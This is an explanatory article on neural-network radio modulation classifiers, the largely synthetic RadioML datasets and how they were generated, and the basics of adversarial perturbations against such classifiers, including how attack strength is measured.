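# Deep Modulation Classifiers and the RadioML Datasets as Targets of Adversarial Attack

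## What does a modulation classifier do, and what does it mean to attack one?

A modulation classifier is a program that identifies the scheme a short stretch of received radio signal uses to carry data. Engineers call this task automatic modulation classification (AMC), "automatic" because the receiver isn't told the scheme in advance. Many recent classifiers are neural networks, and since 2018 researchers have shown that weak, deliberately computed signals can make these networks give wrong answers. Most of this work used networks trained on RadioML, a family of largely synthetic datasets. How far the results apply to working receivers depends on how closely those datasets resemble real received signals.

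### How a radio signal carries data

A transmitter sends data by varying the amplitude, phase or frequency of a carrier, which is a sine wave at a chosen frequency. It sends the data in symbols, short intervals in which the wave takes one of an agreed set of states. The number of states determines how many bits each symbol carries. PySDR's *Digital Modulation*, a chapter of an online textbook on software radio, covers the common schemes. Binary phase-shift keying (BPSK) uses two phases, 0 and 180 degrees, to carry one bit per symbol. Quadrature phase-shift keying (QPSK) uses four phases, 90 degrees apart, to carry two. 16-QAM, a form of quadrature amplitude modulation, uses sixteen combinations of amplitude and phase to carry four. Frequency-shift keying changes the carrier's frequency. For example, a four-level transmitter near 1.2 GHz might switch between 1.1997, 1.1999, 1.2001 and 1.2003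 GHz.

The receiver records the wave as pairs of numbers. Any sine wave with amplitude A and phase φ is the sum of a cosine and a sine of the same frequency f:

A cos(2πft − φ) = I cos(2πft) + Q sin(2πft), where A = √(I² + Q²) and tan φ = Q/I.

I is the in-phase component and Q is the quadrature component. The receiver removes the carrier and measures I and Q at regular intervals. Each pair of measurements is one I/Q sample. PySDR's *IQ Sampling* gives the example I = 0.7, Q = −0.4, which describes a wave of amplitude 0.806 at an angle of −29.7 degrees. A receiver with a sample rate of 2 MHz delivers two million pairs per second.

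Engineers treat each pair as a complex number, I + jQ, and plot it as a point in a plane. The set of points that a scheme allows is its constellation. BPSK has two opposite points, QPSK has four on a circle, and 16-QAM usually has a four-by-four grid. Stanford's *Lecture 7* describes the symbols as real numbers in amplitude-shift keying, complex numbers of magnitude one in phase-shift keying, and complex numbers of varying magnitude in QAM.

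Constellations reach the receiver distorted by what radio engineers call impairments, so a classifier cannot identify a modulation just by counting points. The delay between the antennas rotates the whole constellation by an unknown angle. Any mismatch between the transmitter's and the receiver's tuning, called the carrier frequency offset, keeps it rotating, so the points smear into rings over time. Reflections overlay delayed copies of the signal, amplifiers distort it, and noise scatters every point. The classifier also receives only a small, fixed number of I/Q samples, called its window. The window is 128 samples in the 2016 edition of RadioML, which most attack papers use, and 1,024 in the 2018 edition. At ten samples per symbol, a rate that PySDR uses for illustration, 128 samples cover about thirteen symbols, too few to include all sixteen points of a 16-QAM grid.

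### Who needs to know the modulation

A receiver needs a modulation classifier when it picks up a signal whose modulation has not been agreed in advance. A telephone on its own network has little need for one, because the network's protocol sets the modulation. A spectrum regulator searching for a source of interference does need one, as does a cognitive radio, which changes its own settings according to the signals it observes. *Automatic Modulation Classification using a Waveform Signature* (2024) places AMC in such a radio between detecting a signal and demodulating it, which means turning symbols back into bits. A wrong label causes the radio to use the wrong demodulator. *Over the Air Deep Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (O'Shea, Roy and Clancy, 2017) adds two other uses, detecting radio faults and dynamic spectrum access, in which devices share frequencies by finding out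 who is using them.

Militaries use modulation classifiers in signals intelligence, which intercepts other people's transmissions, and in electronic warfare, which identifies hostile emitters and jams or deceives them. Deliberate attacks matter more here than in a regulator's spectrum monitoring because the targets always have a reason to want their signals misclassified.

### Likelihood tests, hand-made features and learned ones

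The oldest principled method calculates how probable the received samples would be under each candidate scheme. Suppose the receiver has reduced the signal to one complex value y per symbol and knows the signal's gain, its phase and the noise power σ². For a candidate constellation, the likelihood of y is then proportional to the average of exp(−|y − s|²/σ²) over the constellation's points s. The receiver multiplies these averages over all symbols and picks the constellation with the largest product. In practice it does not know the gain or the phase. *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026) lists the three standard variants, which differ in how they handle the unknowns. The average likelihood ratio test averages over an assumed distribution of them, the generalised test inserts the values that fit best, and the hybrid test averages over some and fits the others.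 When the assumed model of signal and noise is correct, averaging gives the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach. However, it requires a good deal of prior knowledge about the channel and, according to *Low Complexity Kolmogorov-Smirnov Modulation Classification* (2011), typically a very large amount of computation.

Feature-based methods trade that optimality for speed. An expert picks a few statistics that differ between schemes and do not depend on nuisances such as phase, and a simple rule uses them to choose a scheme. One such statistic is the average of a power of the samples. The squares of the BPSK symbols +1 and −1 are both 1, so they average 1, whereas the squares of the QPSK symbols 1, j, −1 and −j alternate between 1 and −1 and average zero. Cumulants are combinations of such averages, and Gaussian noise adds nothing to those above the second order. One fourth-order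 cumulant is the mean of x⁴ minus three times the square of the mean of x². For noise-free symbols of unit power, its magnitude is 2 for BPSK, 1 for QPSK, 0.68 for 16-QAM, 0.62 for 64-QAM and 0.60 for 256-QAM, and rotating the constellation does not change it. The classifier measures the cumulant and chooses the scheme with the nearest theoretical value. A short noisy window cannot separate 0.62 from 0.60, so *Waveform Signature* combines twenty features built from cumulants of the second to the tenth order. Higher-order cumulants differ more between schemes in theory, but estimates of them fluctuate more.

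Cyclostationary statistics exploit the fixed rate at which symbols follow one another. Even when the data are random, the signal's statistics repeat with the symbol period. Multiplying the signal by a delayed copy of itself can therefore produce a tone at the symbol rate, whereas stationary noise produces no such tone. Cyclic cumulants apply this idea at higher orders, and *Sequential Change Point Detection* traces them through work by Marchand, Spooner and Dobre. Reliable estimates require many symbols. As with all hand-made features, specialists also have to choose the features and tune the decision rule by hand, and *Automatic Modulation Classification via Green Machine Learning* (2026) attributes the turn to learned features to this drawback.

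Deep learning removed that step. A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a table of adjustable numbers (the weights), adds an offset and applies a simple non-linear function, such as one that sets negative values to zero. The last layer gives each modulation scheme a score, and the network picks the scheme with the highest. Training runs many labelled signals through the network and adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, a number that measures how wrong the scores are. O'Shea and colleagues compared the two approaches. Their feature-based classifier reduced each window of 1,024 I/Q samples (2,048 numbers) to 28 statistics, which discarded what they call "the vast majority of the data". Their networks took the raw samples, scaled only to a common power. On eleven relatively easy schemes, simulated with noise at high signal strength,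 the best network labelled 99.8% of windows correctly, compared with 94.6% for the feature-based classifier.

Some classifiers still use hand-made statistics. *Deep-Learning-Based Classification of Digitally Modulated Signals* (Snoap, 2023) feeds estimated cyclic cumulants into a neural network, so only the decision is learned. But most of the attacks discussed below were aimed at networks that work on raw I/Q samples, where no one has chosen which properties of the signal the answer depends on.

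### Two ways to state the noise

Every accuracy figure for a modulation classifier applies to a particular signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. Engineers express SNR in decibels (dB), as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. A ratio of 2 is about 3 dB, 10 is 10 dB, and 100 is 20 dB. At 0 dB, the signal and noise have equal power.

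The definition leaves open which noise to count. Receiver noise is, to a good approximation, white: as PySDR's *Noise and Random Variables* explains, its spectrum is flat over the whole observed band. A signal often fills only part of that band. Total SNR divides the signal's power by all the noise in the sampled band, while in-band SNR divides it by the noise inside the signal's own bandwidth. With white noise the two differ by a fixed amount:

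in-band SNR [dB] = total SNR [dB] + 10 log₁₀(sampled bandwidth / signal bandwidth).

If a signal fills one eighth of the sampled band and the total SNR is 0 dB, seven eighths of the noise lies outside the signal's frequencies, where a filter can remove it. Only one eighth of the noise then remains, so the in-band SNR is about 9 dB. The same recording can therefore look nearly hopeless or fairly easy, depending on which SNR is reported. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Measurement Bandwidth*, a note on laboratory measurements, Paschotta (2009) calls it meaningless to quote a signal-to-noise level without the bandwidth and complains that scientific papers do so fairly often. Radio papers also use Es/N0, the energy of one symbol divided by the noise power per hertz, and O'Shea and colleagues plot accuracy against it. Es/N0 equals the in-band SNR when the signal's bandwidth in hertz equals its symbol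 rate.

### What counts as an attack

An adversarial perturbation is a small signal computed to make a classifier err when added to its input. Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, define it as the smallest r that changes the network's label when added to an input x. They measure size by the Euclidean norm, the square root of the summed squares, because in radio it corresponds to transmitted power. Adesina, Hsieh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data*, give the example of a QPSK signal that a classifier labels as 16-QAM after an attacker adds such a perturbation.

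Ordinary jamming also adds power to a signal, but without using any knowledge of the classifier. A window of 128 I/Q samples is a list of 256 numbers, or a point in 256-dimensional space. Anyone who has the classifier's weights can compute the gradient at that point, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A perturbation along the gradient puts all its power into raising the loss. A random perturbation of equal power typically has only a sixteenth of its length along the gradient (one over the square root of 256), and half the time that component lowers the loss instead. This is the main reason an adversarial perturbation can succeed at a power at which noise would do little.

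The attacker needs the classifier's weights to compute the gradient. A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the classifier. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know the weights, and usually builds a substitute network, computes the perturbation on that, and relies on the tendency of different networks to fail on the same inputs. Sadeghi and Larsson list three assumptions behind their white-box attack, only the first of which is about the classifier: the attacker knows the network, knows the exact signal that the receiver is about to classify, and can line up the perturbation with it sample by sample. A paper can drop one of these assumptions and keep the others, so the label "black-box" alone is a poor guide to how realistic an attack is.

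Sadeghi and Larsson also introduced the two measures of strength that later papers use. The perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) is the power of the perturbation divided by the power of the signal. The perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) is the power of the perturbation divided by the power of the noise. In decibels,

PNR = PSR + SNR.

Suppose the signal has a power of 100 units, the noise 10 and the perturbation 1. The SNR is 10 dB. The perturbation has a hundredth of the signal's power, so the PSR is −20 dB, and a tenth of the noise's, so the PNR is −10 dB. If the noise falls to 1 unit, the PSR stays at −20 dB but the PNR rises to 0 dB. Sadeghi and Larsson call a perturbation quasi-imperceptible when its PNR is at most 0 dB, meaning it is no stronger than the noise. Like the SNR, this test depends on the band over which the noise is measured. If a perturbation is as strong as all the noise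 in the sampled band but is concentrated in the eighth of the band that the signal fills, it is 9 dB stronger than the noise there, and an operator looking at the spectrum could well notice it.

### Stored samples and transmitted waves

In a computed attack, the researcher opens a file of I/Q samples, adds the perturbation to them and passes the sum to the classifier, so the perturbation arrives exactly as designed. An attacker in the field has to transmit the perturbation because they cannot edit the receiver's memory. The signal and perturbation travel by different paths, and the classifier receives them added together with noise. As Adesina and colleagues point out, such an attacker also normally cannot query the classifier, whereas many image and text classifiers accept queries from anyone.

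The path weakens the perturbation and rotates its phase, and the rotation can matter as much as the loss of power. If the path rotates a perturbation that points along the gradient by an angle θ relative to the signal, its effect on the loss is, to a first approximation, multiplied by cos θ. The effect is halved at 60 degrees and disappears at 90 degrees, and at 180 degrees the perturbation pushes the network towards the correct answer. An over-the-air attacker therefore needs either an estimate of the path to the receiver or a perturbation that works under many rotations, and must also get around the timing problem. The attacker's substitute network is also less useful, because the signals used to train it came through the attacker's channel rather than the victim's.

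An attacker who wants to hide their own signal's modulation from an eavesdropper avoids some of these difficulties. They know the signal and can add the perturbation before sending it, so the timing is exact and the perturbation travels the same path as the signal. But as Adesina and colleagues describe, the intended receiver must still be able to decode the message, so the perturbation must cause few bit errors, or no more than the link's error-correcting code can repair.

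## What is in the RadioML datasets, and how were they made?

RadioML is a series of four public datasets of short radio signals, each labelled with its modulation and signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). Three date from 2016, and a larger one is dated 2018. All the signals in the 2016 sets were computed with GNU Radio, a free toolkit for building radios in software. *Radio Machine Learning Dataset Generation with GNU Radio* (O'Shea and West, 2016) describes the program that generated them step by step.

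### From text and speech to modulated signals

O'Shea and West generate the digitally modulated signals from the complete works of Shakespeare in plain text. For the analog schemes, which need a continuous signal, they use the first episode of the podcast *Serial*, which is mostly speech with some interludes and pauses. Some bit patterns occur far more often than others in English text, so a randomiser scrambles the text until all symbols are equally likely. Otherwise, a classifier could learn the statistics of English instead of those of the modulation.

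The speech gets no such treatment, and its pauses cause classification errors. O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy (2016), in *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks*, trained the first published network on these data and found that it confused broadcast-style frequency modulation with one form of amplitude modulation. When the speaker is silent, both transmitters send the same bare carrier, so no classifier can tell those windows apart, even without noise.

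The next step is modulation. For phase-shift keying, QAM and pulse-amplitude modulation (PAM, which varies only the amplitude), an add-on module called gr-mapper turns groups of bits into constellation points. The frequency-shift and analog schemes use modulators that come with GNU Radio. Abrupt jumps between constellation points would spread the signal over a wide band, so a filter smooths the transitions, a step called pulse shaping. The generator uses a root-raised-cosine filter, a common choice, with an excess bandwidth of 0.35, so the signal occupies a bandwidth of 1.35 times its symbol rate.

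All the digital schemes share one symbol rate, about eight samples per symbol. O'Shea and West wanted the signals to be as similar as possible in symbol rate and bandwidth, which stops a classifier from using either as a shortcut. At this rate, a 128-sample window covers 16 symbols, though O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy say it covers between 8 and 16. *Deep Learning Models for Wireless Signal Classification with Distributed Low-Cost Spectrum Sensors* (Rajendran, Meert and colleagues, 2017) lists four samples per symbol for the same family of data, but the figure of eight comes from the data's creators.

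O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy's network also labelled some 8PSK windows, which use eight phases, as QPSK. One explanation they give is that a run of 8PSK symbols may happen to use only four phases that also form a QPSK constellation. Each symbol after the first has a one-in-two chance of falling in the same set of four, so this should happen in about one in 128 windows of eight symbols and one in 32,768 windows of sixteen. Most of these errors therefore probably have another cause.

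### The simulated channel

The signal then passes through GNU Radio's dynamic channel model, which imitates what happens between the transmitter and the receiver's memory. O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy write the received signal r(t) in a form equivalent to

r(t) = e^(jθ(t)) ∫ s(c(t − τ)) h(τ) dτ + n(t).

Here s is the transmitted signal, c is the receiver's drifting clock, h(τ) is the strength and phase of the copy that arrives with delay τ, θ is the phase drift caused by mistuning, and n is noise. Each term corresponds to a stage of the simulation.

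The clock stage simulates a receiver that samples slightly too fast or too slowly. It moves forward by 1 + ε input samples for every output sample, where ε wanders randomly within fixed limits near zero. If ε were 0.001, the last sample of a 128-sample window would be out of place by about an eighth of a sample.

The tuning stage multiplies the signal by an oscillator whose frequency drifts slowly. This produces a carrier frequency offset, which can distort the signal much more. An offset of one thousandth of the sample rate rotates the constellation by 0.36 degrees per sample, or 46 degrees over 128 samples, slightly more than the angle between neighbouring 8PSK points.

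The fading stage adds reflections and varies their strength over time. It sums several sine waves with random phases to make the variation realistically random. It can produce Rayleigh fading, in which the receiver has no dominant direct path, or Rician fading, in which a direct path accompanies the reflections.

Last, the simulation adds white Gaussian noise to reach the desired SNR. If the label means total SNR, as this description suggests, the signal is easier to classify than one would expect from the label. With eight samples per symbol and an excess bandwidth of 0.35, a digital signal fills about a sixth of the sampled band, so its in-band SNR is about 7.7 dB higher than its total SNR.

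### Cutting, scaling and storing

The simulation produces a long stream of samples, which the creators cut into windows of 128. O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy (2016) describe starting a new window every 64 samples, so each window shares half its samples with the next, while O'Shea and West (2016) describe taking segments from random positions. If windows overlap, a random split into training and test data can put the same samples in both, which may make a classifier look better than it is.

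O'Shea and West then scaled each window to unit energy, so the squares of its 256 numbers add up to one. They did this to remove simulation artifacts that would not reliably appear in a real experiment, such as absolute signal strength, which depends on distance and the receiver's gain.

Because the scaling comes after the noise is added, it fixes the combined energy of signal and noise. The signal supplies 91% of a window's energy at a total SNR of 10 dB, half at 0 dB, and only 9% at −10 dB. This affects the strength of an attack whose perturbation is set relative to the energy of the stored window. A perturbation 20 dB below that energy has a PSR close to −20 dB at high SNR, but about −9.6 dB at an SNR of −10 dB, because most of the window's energy is then noise.

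Each window is stored as a 2×128 array, with I in one row and Q in the other. O'Shea and West chose this format because the neural-network software of the time supported complex numbers poorly.

### The four releases

*A light neural network for modulation detection under impairments* (Courtat and du Mas des Bourboux, 2020) describes all four releases side by side. The SNR rises in steps of 2 dB in each.

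| Release | Modulations | SNR range | Samples per window | Windows per modulation and SNR | Total windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016.04C | 11 | −20 to 18 dB | 128 | uneven | 162,060 |
| 2016.10A | 11 | −20 to 18 dB | 128 | 1,000 | 220,000 |
| 2016.10B | 10 | −20 to 18 dB | 128 | 6,000 | 1,200,000 |
| 2018.01A | 24 | −20 to 30 dB | 1,024 | 4,096 | 2,555,904 |

2016.10A has 1,000 windows for each combination of its 11 modulations and 20 SNRs (−20 to 18 dB), or 220,000 in total. 2018.01A has 4,096 for each combination of its 24 modulations and 26 SNRs (−20 to 30 dB), or 2,555,904 in total. The total for 2016.04C is not divisible by 11 × 20, so some combinations of modulation and SNR must have more windows than others. DeepSig, a company that O'Shea and Clancy named as an affiliation in 2017, later hosted the data. Its old download page described 2016.10A as a "cleaner and more normalized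 version" that replaces 2016.04C.

RadioML 2016.10A contains eight digital and three analog modulations. Among the digital ones, BPSK, QPSK and 8PSK use constellation points at different phases, 16-QAM and 64-QAM arrange the points in a grid, and PAM4 uses four amplitude levels. The other two, GFSK and CPFSK, are forms of frequency-shift keying that avoid abrupt changes. GFSK smooths the data with a Gaussian filter, and CPFSK keeps the phase continuous. The analog modulations are wideband frequency modulation (WBFM), which is used for FM broadcasting, and two forms of amplitude modulation, AM-DSB and AM-SSB. AM-DSB transmits both sidebands, the mirror-image bands on either side of the carrier, while AM-SSB transmits only one. Some early papers list BFSK, plain two-frequency keying, where later ones list GFSK.

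2016.10B does not contain AM-SSB. DeepSig's old page offers it as the larger version of 2016.10A, "including AM-SSB", but that label is almost certainly a mistake. Courtat and du Mas des Bourboux write that 2016.10B removes AM-SSB, leaving ten modulations. Among other papers that use the file, *Deep Neural Network Architectures for Modulation Classification* (2017) lists WBFM and AM-DSB as its only analog schemes, and *ClST* (2023), *AMC-Net* (2023) and *RadioLLM* (2025) also omit AM-SSB. The file's size is further evidence. According to *Enhancing Automatic Modulation Recognition for IoT Applications Using Transformers* (2024), it has 6,000 windows for each modulation at each SNR. Ten modulations then give the known total of 1.2 million windows, whereas eleven would give 1.32 million.

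The 2018 release is a harder test, with 19 digital and 5 analog modulation schemes. O'Shea and colleagues describe its design in their 2017 paper on over-the-air classification. The digital schemes range from on-off keying, which switches the carrier on and off, to 256-QAM and 128-APSK, which arranges its 128 points in rings. Such dense constellations are normally used on very clean links, for example to satellites. The creators combined them with heavier impairments than those links have and with short windows, so that no classifier should come near 100% accuracy on the full set.

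Many windows in the 2016 data came from one long simulated stream whose clock and tuning drifted slowly. For the newer synthetic signals, the program draws fresh values for every window: an excess bandwidth between 0.1 and 0.4, a carrier phase between 0 and 360 degrees, a timing offset, clock and tuning errors, and a set of reflections. DeepSig's old page also lists over-the-air recordings, although the 2017 paper's recordings were all made at about 10 dB and the file is spread evenly over 26 noise levels.

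The SNR scales also differ. The 2017 paper gives the range as Es/N0, which is 9 dB higher than total SNR at eight samples per symbol. A window labelled 0 dB in the 2018 set may therefore be considerably noisier than one labelled 0 dB in the 2016 sets.

Researchers often use only part of a release, which makes their accuracy figures hard to compare. Rajendran and colleagues left out windows below −10 dB because their network learned slowly from them, and Courtat and du Mas des Bourboux dropped all windows with negative SNRs. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attack on Modulation Classification* (2019) excluded the three analog schemes, leaving 160,000 windows. *ClST* reports 1,064,960 windows for 2018.01A, which equals the total for ten of that release's 24 modulations. *Efficient Automatic Modulation Classification for Next-Generation Wireless Networks* (2026) used half of the same release because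 of hardware limits.

### The case for synthetic data

O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy acknowledged in 2016 that machine-learning researchers generally distrust simulated training data, but argued that radio is "a bit of a special case". Unlike the light that reaches a camera, a digital radio signal is computed from bits by fixed rules. A simulator that follows the same rules, with the same pulse shaping and realistic data, can produce the same signal. The channel is harder to reproduce, and they admitted to making simplifying assumptions about it, which they considered reasonable because engineers have good models of fading, oscillator drift and noise. They still called training on real data important and said they would address it further in future work.

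The argument about transmitters is sound for the numbers a transmitter computes, but those numbers then pass through analog electronics, and the generator O'Shea and West describe does not model amplifier distortion. The argument about channels depends on which effects the model includes and how strong they are. O'Shea and West list interference from other transmitters, on the same and neighbouring channels, among the effects found in virtually every real system, but their channel model omits it. A receiver monitoring a crowded band will encounter such interference constantly.

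These gaps matter less for the datasets' original purpose, which was to compare classifiers on a common task. If two networks learn from the same simplified signals, their relative accuracy is informative even if both would be less accurate on signals from a real antenna. The simulation must be much more realistic if the same data are used to predict how a working receiver will behave under attack.

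### How the datasets became the default

The datasets spread because they were easy to use. O'Shea and West published the signals as a Python file, along with the code that generated them and an example classifier. They urged researchers to use that file instead of generating their own, so that results would be comparable. DeepSig later offered the releases free under a licence for non-commercial use, and promised on its page that newcomers could start without collecting or generating any data. Researchers did not need a powerful computer either. O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy trained their network in about nine minutes on one graphics card, and they published its accuracy, which later researchers could try to improve on.

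By July 2017, Rajendran and colleagues were calling 2016.10A a standard dataset. They also used the public code to generate a variant with two symbol rates and windows of up to 512 samples. In *MIGOU-MOD*, Utrilla (2020) fed the same text and speech through the generator's code into a real transmitter and recorded the result with a low-power receiver. The review *Deep Learning Based Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2022) found that most research on the task used the original 2016.10A dataset.

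The datasets' popularity then became a reason to keep using them. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attack on Modulation Classification* cites 2016.10A's public availability and its use in the literature as reasons for choosing it. Neither reason concerns how closely the signals resemble those a receiver picks up in actual use. *HFEMCNet* (September 2026) still calls 2016.10A, 2016.10B and 2018.01A widely used benchmarks.

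O'Shea and West had hoped to publish better datasets at least once or twice a year. DeepSig's old page lists only one release after 2016, the 2018 set. The company now offers its datasets for "historical and educational usage" and says it cannot support them. It does not recommend using them with OmniSIG, its signal-recognition software. For new work, DeepSig advises researchers and engineers to create their own datasets from real data.

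## How do the convolutional, recurrent and transformer classifiers work?

All the networks trained on RadioML take a window of I/Q samples and return one probability per modulation scheme. They differ mainly in how they combine samples from different times. A convolutional network applies short filters to neighbouring samples, a recurrent network steps through the window in order, and a transformer compares every part of the window with every other part.

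### One window through the 2016 network

In 2016, O'Shea and colleagues published a network with two convolutional layers and two dense layers alongside the first RadioML data. Sadeghi and Larsson, who attacked it, call it VT-CNN2. The 2016 paper shows filters from a smaller version, which has 64 in the first convolutional layer and 16 in the second, while the public code has 256 and 80. The table follows one window through the public version, trained on eleven modulation schemes.

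| Stage | Array size | Weights and offsets |
|---|---|---|
| Input window | 2 × 128 | none |
| First convolutional layer, 256 filters of 1 × 3 | 2 × 130 × 256 | 1,024 |
| Second convolutional layer, 80 filters of 2 × 3 | 1 × 132 × 80 | 122,960 |
| The same numbers in one list | 10,560 | none |
| Dense layer | 256 | 2,703,616 |
| Output layer | 11 | 2,827 |

The network has 2,830,427 adjustable numbers, or parameters, in total. With seven schemes instead of eleven, the same layers have 2,829,399, the count that Courtat and du Mas des Bourboux give for the network.

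A convolutional filter is a short list of weights that the layer slides along the signal. A filter in the first layer covers three consecutive values in one row, either I or Q, and computes

output at n = max(0, w₁x(n − 1) + w₂x(n) + w₃x(n + 1) + b).

A filter with weights of −1, 0 and 1 gives a large output wherever the signal is rising. O'Shea and colleagues plotted the trained filters and found simple edge and gradient detectors of this kind. The code pads each row with two zeros at each end, so a three-sample filter fits in 130 positions. Applying 256 filters to both rows gives a 2 × 130 × 256 array.

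The second layer is the first to combine I with Q. Each of its filters covers both rows, three neighbouring positions and all 256 outputs of the first layer, so it has 1,536 weights and one offset. With another round of added zeros, the layer's output has a single row and measures 1 × 132 × 80.

O'Shea and colleagues expected the convolutional layers to act as matched filters. A matched filter, used in conventional receivers, multiplies the incoming signal by the known shape of a symbol and adds up the products, which averages out much of the noise. But two layers of three-sample filters span only five samples, and a RadioML symbol lasts about eight, so these layers cannot cover a whole symbol or compare two. The dense layer has to do this instead, with each of its 256 units computing a weighted sum of all 10,560 convolutional outputs. This layer holds more than 95% of the network's parameters.

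The output layer computes a score a for each scheme, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

p(scheme k) = exp(a_k) / Σ exp(a_j), with the sum running over all the schemes.

If QPSK scores 4, 8PSK scores 3 and the other nine schemes score 0, QPSK gets a probability of 65%, 8PSK 24%, and the others about 1% each. The training loss is minus the natural logarithm of the correct scheme's probability, so it is 0.43 if the signal was QPSK and 1.43 if it was 8PSK.

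O'Shea and colleagues reported an accuracy of 64.4% over all SNRs. They used about 160,000 windows for training and testing, which matches the size of 2016.04C, not 2016.10A, the release used in most later papers. Courtat and du Mas des Bourboux trained the network on both releases and measured 93% accuracy on 2016.04C but 84% on 2016.10A, counting only windows at 0 dB and above.

### Residual networks for longer windows

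VT-CNN2's dense layer needs separate weights for every position in the window. For windows of 1,024 samples, Courtat and du Mas des Bourboux count 21,179,479 parameters, more than seven times as many as for 128. The residual network that O'Shea and colleagues published in 2017 for their 24-scheme data avoids this growth by shortening the signal first. Six blocks of convolutional layers, which they call residual stacks, each halve its length:

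The convolutional classifier takes an input of 2 channels by 1,024 samples and shortens it in six stages. The first stage increases the number of channels to 32, where it stays, and every stage halves the length, so the final output is 32 × 16.

Only 512 numbers reach the dense layers, which have 128, 128 and 24 units. The whole network has 236,344 parameters.

Deep stacks of layers are hard to train because the gradient can fade as it passes back through them. A residual unit adds its input x to the output of its layers, F(x), so it computes y = x + F(x). The gradient can then pass back through the addition undiminished, and the layers only have to learn a correction to x.

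On eleven easy schemes at high SNR, this network reached 99.8% accuracy, against 98.3% for a plain convolutional network of similar size. On all 24 schemes, with a million simulated training windows and slight tuning errors, it labelled about 95% correctly at high SNR. With fewer than about 4,000 training windows, it did little better than guessing, and each doubling up to a million added between 5 and 20 percentage points to its accuracy.

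Accuracy also depended on the simulated channel. In a comparison with about 240,000 windows per channel model, high-SNR accuracy ranged from about 59% to around 80%. Surprisingly, tuning errors raised accuracy. O'Shea and colleagues suggest that the rotated and stretched signals had a regularising effect, in which the extra variety kept the network from fitting its training examples too closely.

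### Recurrent networks on amplitude and phase

Rajendran and colleagues (2017) changed both the network and the input, converting each I/Q pair to an amplitude, √(I² + Q²), and a phase, the angle of the point (I, Q). Rotating the whole constellation changes the I and Q values, but it leaves the amplitudes the same and shifts every phase by the same constant. A carrier frequency offset adds a steady slope to the phase. A network that works on I and Q has to learn these relationships from examples.

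Their network is a long short-term memory (LSTM), a type of recurrent network. It processes one sample at a time and carries a list of numbers, the cell state c, from each sample to the next:

c(t) = f(t) c(t − 1) + i(t) g(t)

h(t) = o(t) tanh c(t)

Here g is the new information, h is the output, and f, i and o are gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the current sample and its own previous output. *A Deep Ensemble-based Wireless Receiver Architecture for Mitigating Adversarial Attacks* (Sahay, Brinton and Love, 2021) explains that the input gate i keeps irrelevant features out, the forget gate f removes old ones, and the output gate o determines what passes to the next layer.

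The forget gate allows the network to connect distant samples. After 128 samples, about a millionth of a value remains if f is 0.9 at every step, but more than a quarter remains if f is 0.99. The gradient shrinks by the same factors as it passes backward through the steps during training, and *Deep Neural Network Architectures for Modulation Classification* credits the forget gate with solving the problem of shrinking gradients in recurrent networks.

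The LSTM is compact because it applies the same weights to every sample. *AI/ML-Based Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2025) reports 200,075 parameters for it, exactly the number in two LSTM layers of 128 units followed by one output layer. It still needs much more computation than MCNet, a convolutional network with about 122,000 parameters. In *AI Empowered Communication and Radar Modulation Recognition*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured 103 million arithmetic operations per window for the LSTM and 5.7 million for MCNet.

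*Deep Learning Based Automatic Modulation Recognition* trained fourteen networks under the same conditions in 2022. The recurrent ones had a clear advantage on RadioML but none on HisarMod2019.1, a simulated dataset on which a simple convolutional network reached 100%. The review offers two explanations. The first is that RadioML carries real text and speech, whose parts are related over time, while HisarMod carries random bits. This is doubtful for the digital schemes, because the RadioML generator scrambles the text before modulation. The second, which seems more plausible, is that the drift in RadioML's clock and tuning links samples across the whole window. If so, part of the recurrent networks' advantage comes from how one simulator models drift.

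### Hybrids of the two

A convolutional long short-term deep neural network (CLDNN) puts convolutional layers before an LSTM. The convolutional layers detect short features, and the LSTM tracks how they change across the window. In the version West and O'Shea introduced in 2017, the LSTM receives the outputs of the first and third convolutional layers, so its input includes both simple and more complex features.

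MCLDNN, the multi-channel version from 2020, has three inputs. One set of filters processes I and Q together, and two others process I alone and Q alone. The network merges the results and passes them to LSTM layers. The 2022 review found that this arrangement gave higher accuracy on RadioML than most single-input networks.

PET-CGDNN borrows from conventional receivers by first estimating the signal's phase and rotating the samples to correct for it. Convolutional layers and a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, then classify the corrected signal. These later layers can be small because they have less variation to handle. *An Efficient Deep Learning Model for Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2021), which introduced the network, reports 71,871 parameters for it, compared with 406,199 for MCLDNN.

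Networks that share one of these names can differ in size. The 2022 review tested two CLDNNs, with 164,433 and 517,643 parameters, and *AI/ML-Based Automatic Modulation Recognition* used one with 632,531. Huang and colleagues' MCLDNN has 108,426 parameters, about a quarter of the usual number. An attack paper that identifies its target only as "a CLDNN" therefore leaves the target partly undefined.

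### Transformers

A transformer processes the whole window at once. Many versions first cut the window into patches, for example splitting 128 samples into eight patches of 16 samples, or about two symbols, each. The first layer turns each patch into a list of numbers and adds a code for its position, since the later steps otherwise don't use the order of the patches.

The central operation is attention. From each patch i the network computes three lists: a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. It multiplies the query of patch i with the key of every patch j, element by element, and sums the products to get a score s_ij. It then applies softmax across j:

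weight_ij = softmax over j of (s_ij / √d), and output_i = Σ weight_ij v_j,

where d is the length of the lists. If the first and last patches contain symbols whose comparison helps to identify the scheme, one layer can compare them directly. An LSTM would have to carry the first one through more than a hundred steps. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of patches, from 64 for eight patches to 4,096 for the 64 patches in a 1,024-sample window.

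MCformer was an early transformer for modulation classification. Radio foundation models build on the same design. Each is a large network trained on many signals and then adapted to particular tasks. *RadioLLM* (2025) adapts a large language model to radio.

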